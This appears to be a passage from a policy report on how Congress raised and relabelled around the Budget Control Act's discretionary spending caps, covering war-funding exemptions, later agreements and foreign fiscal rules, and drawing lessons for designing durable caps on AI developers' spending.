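Having separate caps for defence and other programmes made it easier to raise both. Some members of Congress would accept more money for defence only if other programmes got the same, so each side could get the increase it wanted by agreeing to the other's. The first two agreements split the money equally, while the later two gave more to defence.

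Congress also promised savings in return, but it could spend the extra money immediately and leave most of the savings to later Congresses. All four agreements extended the automatic cuts to mandatory programmes, together moving their end date from 2021 to 2029.

The next table shows the combined caps in billions of dollars, based on figures from the Congressional Research Service and the Office of Management and Budget's (OMB's) *OMB Sequestration Update Report to the President and Congress* (2021). OMB is the White House's budget office and decides whether Congress has kept to the caps.

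| Fiscal year | Original cap | After the automatic reduction | Final cap | Final limit with exempt funding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2014 | 1,066 | 973 | 1,012 | 1,111 |
| 2015 | 1,086 | 994 | 1,014 | 1,101 |
| 2016 | 1,107 | 1,015 | 1,067 | 1,151 |
| 2018 | 1,156 | 1,065 | 1,208 | 1,406 |
| 2019 | 1,182 | 1,092 | 1,244 | 1,360 |
| 2021 | 1,234 | 1,146 | 1,298 | 1,592 |

The last column is close to what Congress granted. In 2021, for example, Congress granted $10 million less than the limit. These amounts are permissions to spend, and agencies often spend the money in later years.

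The final caps were a total of $228 billion lower than the original ones from 2014 to 2017 and $258 billion higher from 2018 to 2021. Over those eight years, Congress therefore restored the whole automatic reduction and added $30 billion. This did not undo all the planned savings, because the original caps were also meant to save money. The Congressional Research Service reports that all the discretionary cuts together were projected to save about $1.5 trillion over ten years, and the automatic reduction was a little over half of that.

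The two-year agreements also made future budgets look tighter than they turned out to be. The Congressional Budget Office, which makes forecasts for Congress, generally had to assume that the caps would hold. The cap for 2018 was $1,065 billion until February of that year, when Congress raised it by 13%.

### The exemption for wars and emergencies

The caps did not restrict money for "overseas contingency operations", chiefly the wars in Afghanistan and Iraq, or for emergencies, because they rose by whatever amount Congress granted for these purposes. Lynch (2019) explains in *Exceptions to the Budget Control Act's Discretionary Spending Limits* that the law neither defined what qualified nor set a maximum. Congress had to label each account separately, and the president had to confirm the label.

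| Fiscal year | War funding ($ billion) | Emergency funding ($ billion) |
|---|---|---|
| 2012 | 127 | 0 |
| 2013 | 99 | 42 |
| 2014 | 92 | under 1 |
| 2015 | 74 | 5 |
| 2016 | 74 | 2 |
| 2017 | 104 | 19 |
| 2018 | 78 | 110 |
| 2019 | 77 | 25 |
| 2020 | 80 | 520 |
| 2021 | 77 | 195 |

War funding came to about $880 billion over the decade, including some for the State Department and foreign aid. Emergency funding was slightly higher, mostly because of the pandemic. Without an exemption for emergencies, Congress would have had to rewrite the caps in 2020 or cut other programmes drastically during a crisis. The war exemption is harder to defend, because by 2012 the fighting in Afghanistan had lasted more than ten years and much of its cost was predictable.

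After 2001, the government kept war funding separate from the ordinary defence budget. In earlier wars, it had moved war costs into the ordinary budget fairly quickly. Extra funding supplied more than two thirds of the defence budget in the first full year of the Korean War and none of it two years later, according to the Congressional Budget Office's *Funding for Overseas Contingency Operations and Its Impact on Defense Spending* (2018). The costs of the Vietnam War were fully in the ordinary budget by 1970.

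### Ordinary costs in the war budget

The Congressional Budget Office estimated that from 2006 to 2018, an average of about $53 billion a year in war funding, in 2019 dollars, went to enduring activities, meaning those that would probably continue in peacetime. The office counted operations that would happen anyway, equipment and buildings that would still need money after the war, and sums that Congress had openly granted for ordinary needs.

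The practice began in 2006, before the caps, when defence leaders widened the list of what war funding could buy to include more advanced equipment and the training of troops before they left the United States. The caps can't have caused this, but they gave the Defense Department a strong reason not to reverse it. The Obama administration planned to move enduring costs back into the ordinary budget between 2017 and 2020, but warned that this would be impossible if the lower caps stayed, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Overseas Contingency Operations Funding*.

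Congress wrote some of the relabelling into its agreements. The 2015 agreement set targets for war funding above what the Defense Department needed for its wars, so the department asked to use about $8 billion of the 2016 money and $5 billion of the 2017 money for ordinary costs. In March 2017, the Trump administration requested another $31 billion, of which only $5 billion was for war. Congress granted about half of the $31 billion and labelled all of what it granted as war funding.

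The clearest sign that the caps influenced which spending was labelled as war funding came in February 2018. Congress raised the caps on 9 February. The Defense Department had asked for $89 billion of war funding for 2019, including about $17 billion for ordinary needs. On 12 February, the day it submitted its request, it moved $20 billion from the war budget to the ordinary one, although nothing had changed in Afghanistan or Iraq since the caps were raised.

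Troop numbers are weaker evidence. The number of American troops in Afghanistan, Iraq and Syria fell by 90% between 2008 and 2019, while the Defense Department's war funding fell by 63%. The department explained that bases and support cost much the same however many troops are in the field. When support forces elsewhere are included, troop numbers fell by 68% between 2009 and 2019, while funding fell by 53%. Fixed costs could plausibly explain this much smaller gap.

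The department's own figures also give a lower estimate of relabelling, with 19% of its war funding from 2015 to 2019, or $68 billion, falling outside the operations in those three countries. The Congressional Budget Office's figure is several times higher because it also counts lasting costs connected with the wars. A naval patrol in the Persian Gulf might both support a war and be part of the navy's peacetime work, so whether paying for it with war funding is relabelling depends on what the navy would have done without the war.

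### Defence funding in 2021

The original defence cap for 2021 was $644 billion. The automatic reduction lowered it to about $590 billion, and the 2019 agreement raised it to $671.5 billion. The Office of Management and Budget's *OMB Final Sequestration Report to the President and Congress* (2021) then added the exempt sums:

671.5 + 69.0 for war + 0.2 for emergencies and estimating differences = $740.7 billion

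That summer, Congress added another $1.0 billion of emergency money. Total defence funding came to $741.8 billion, which matched the adjusted limit to the nearest million dollars, so Congress had complied with the cap on paper.

The administration had also requested $69 billion for war. Only $20.5 billion of this was for direct war costs, according to the Congressional Budget Office's *Long-Term Implications of the 2021 Future Years Defense Program* (2020). Another $32.5 billion was for enduring activities and $16 billion for ordinary budget costs. If Congress divided the money as the administration had asked, ordinary and enduring defence funding was:

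671.5 + 32.5 + 16.0 = $720 billion

This was 7% above the cap. In the formula at the start of this report, the planned excess was $48.5 billion and the share substituted was 100%, so the real reduction from the Defense Department's stated plan was zero. The department might have asked for more without a cap, so the reduction from what it wanted may have been larger.

The department planned to put most of these costs back into the ordinary budget in 2022, once the caps had expired. War funding would fall to about $19 billion, while total defence funding would stay about the same after inflation.

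### How much the caps reduced spending

Total discretionary funding, including funding exempt from the caps, fell from $1,180 billion in 2012 to $1,101 billion in 2015. Lower war funding accounted for $53 billion of the decrease. Lower caps accounted for only $29 billion, about 3% of the capped amount, though inflation made the real cut larger.

Comparing 2015 with 2012 may understate the caps' effect, because discretionary funding would probably have grown without them. The final cap for 2015 was $72 billion below Congress's original cap for that year. If Congress would otherwise have spent up to the original cap, the actual reduction was closer to $72 billion, minus whatever Congress moved into the exempt categories.

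Total federal spending, including mandatory programmes, averaged 23.7% of the economy from 2009 to 2011 and 20.7% from 2012 to 2019. *Expiration of the Discretionary Spending Limits* (Lynch and Driessen, 2022) attributes the fall partly to the caps and partly to the end of the stimulus programmes that followed the financial crisis. The size of each effect is hard to estimate because there was no similar Congress without caps to compare with.

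Congress raised the caps by more when staying within them would have required much larger sacrifices. Without the 2018 agreement, the defence cap would have been $549 billion that year, slightly below the previous year's. Congress also raised the caps scheduled for 2020 and 2021. Jim Mattis, a former defence secretary, said that under the original caps for those years the country could not sustain its 2018 defence strategy, which aimed to keep an advantage over Russia and China.

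The caps probably bound for about four years, though they loosened gradually from 2014 and the war budget provided a way around them from the beginning. In frontier AI, a four-year restraint could matter a great deal even if developers later abandoned it.

### The Fiscal Responsibility Act

Congress tried again to cap spending in 2023, during another dispute over government borrowing. House Republicans first proposed ten years of caps, which would have reduced ordinary discretionary spending by more than $3.5 trillion. Hourihan (2023) calculated in *Proposed House Budget Would Reduce Federal R&D By An Estimated $442 Billion* that the caps would cut federal research funding by 19%.

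The Fiscal Responsibility Act, which President Biden signed that June, was much milder. It backed its caps with automatic cuts only in 2024 and 2025. The 2024 cap was about $886 billion for defence and $704 billion for everything else. For 2026 to 2029, the Act set limits that only Congress's own procedures would enforce. A member can object to a bill that exceeds such a limit, but according to Lynch and Driessen, the objection can usually be waived by a simple majority in the House and by three fifths of the Senate.

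The negotiators also made side agreements, outside the Act, that allowed about $69 billion of additional non-defence funding in 2024, partly by cancelling unspent money from earlier years and partly by labelling new money as emergency funding. That brought the total to about $773 billion, or 10% above the published cap. Those cancellations may save little, because agencies might never have spent the money. Supporters could reply that without this flexibility there would have been no agreement and therefore no caps.

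The enforceable caps ended in September 2025. In July, while they were still in force, Congress passed a budget law that provided about $150 billion for defence over several years. The law classed this money as mandatory spending, which the discretionary caps did not cover. The end of the caps therefore can't explain the increase, but the law shows how easily Congress can move a programme between discretionary and mandatory spending.

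### Fiscal rules in other countries

Many governments limit their own deficits, debt or spending. *Do Fiscal Rules Constrain Fiscal Policy?* (Heinemann, Moessinger and Yeter, 2018) combined the results of 30 studies of such rules using meta-regression, which looks for an overall effect and tests whether differences in study design explain why the results vary. The rules appeared to restrain governments, but the effect was weaker in studies that accounted for the possibility that careful governments are more likely to adopt rules. If voters who dislike debt elect a frugal government and also demand a deficit rule, for example, a simple comparison will overstate the rule's effect because the voters' preferences also reduce the deficit.

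*What Do Deficits Tell Us about Debt?* (von Hagen and Wolff, 2006) looks for creative accounting in the European Union, whose rules limit deficits to 3% of GDP. It compares each government's reported deficit with the increase in its debt. If a government reports a deficit of €30 billion but its debt rises by €40 billion, the other €10 billion is a "stock-flow adjustment". An adjustment can have an innocent cause, such as a change in exchange rates, but a government can also create one by disguising a subsidy as an investment in a state-owned company.

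They found that the EU's rules had led governments to use these adjustments to hide deficits. The tendency was strongest for the part of the deficit caused by a weak economy, when a real cut would have been most painful. Relabelling in the American defence budget followed a similar pattern, since the department had less need of it when Congress raised the caps.

The two studies are compatible, because a rule can reduce real deficits somewhat and reported deficits by more. In that case, a study that relies only on reported deficits will overstate the rule's effect, which is a reason to treat even the cautious estimates as upper limits.

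### When the capped party can change the cap

Congress needed a majority in the House, usually 60 of 100 votes in the Senate, and the president's signature to raise its caps, yet it changed them for every year from 2013 to 2021. The caps were soft in Kornai's sense, because after the first agreement or two to raise them, agencies had good reason to expect another. A company's board can change an internal limit far more easily, and OpenAI removed its cap on investor returns once it found the cap inconvenient.

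A company that wanted its cap on research spending to last could give an outside body, such as an independent foundation or a government agency, a veto over changes to the cap. It could also publish its spending against the original cap after every amendment. The White House budget office did this for Congress, so anyone can see how far the caps moved. Congress still raised the caps, but it could not present the higher limits as the original plan.

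The exemptions would need limits as well. From 2012 to 2018, the two exemptions without a ceiling, for war and emergencies, made up about 93% of exempt funding. The exemption for disaster relief had a ceiling based on average funding over the previous ten years, but after three hurricanes in 2017, Congress labelled $23.5 billion of disaster relief as emergency funding. An AI developer with a limited exemption for safety research and an unlimited one for security could likewise label any project that served both purposes as security.

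A government could find a cap on private AI companies easier to keep than a cap on its own spending, because it would not be restricting itself. But it might also want the companies' tax revenue or their help with defence, and could loosen the cap to get them. Two-year agreements would add to the pressure to loosen it, because developers would sign contracts expecting the next increase.
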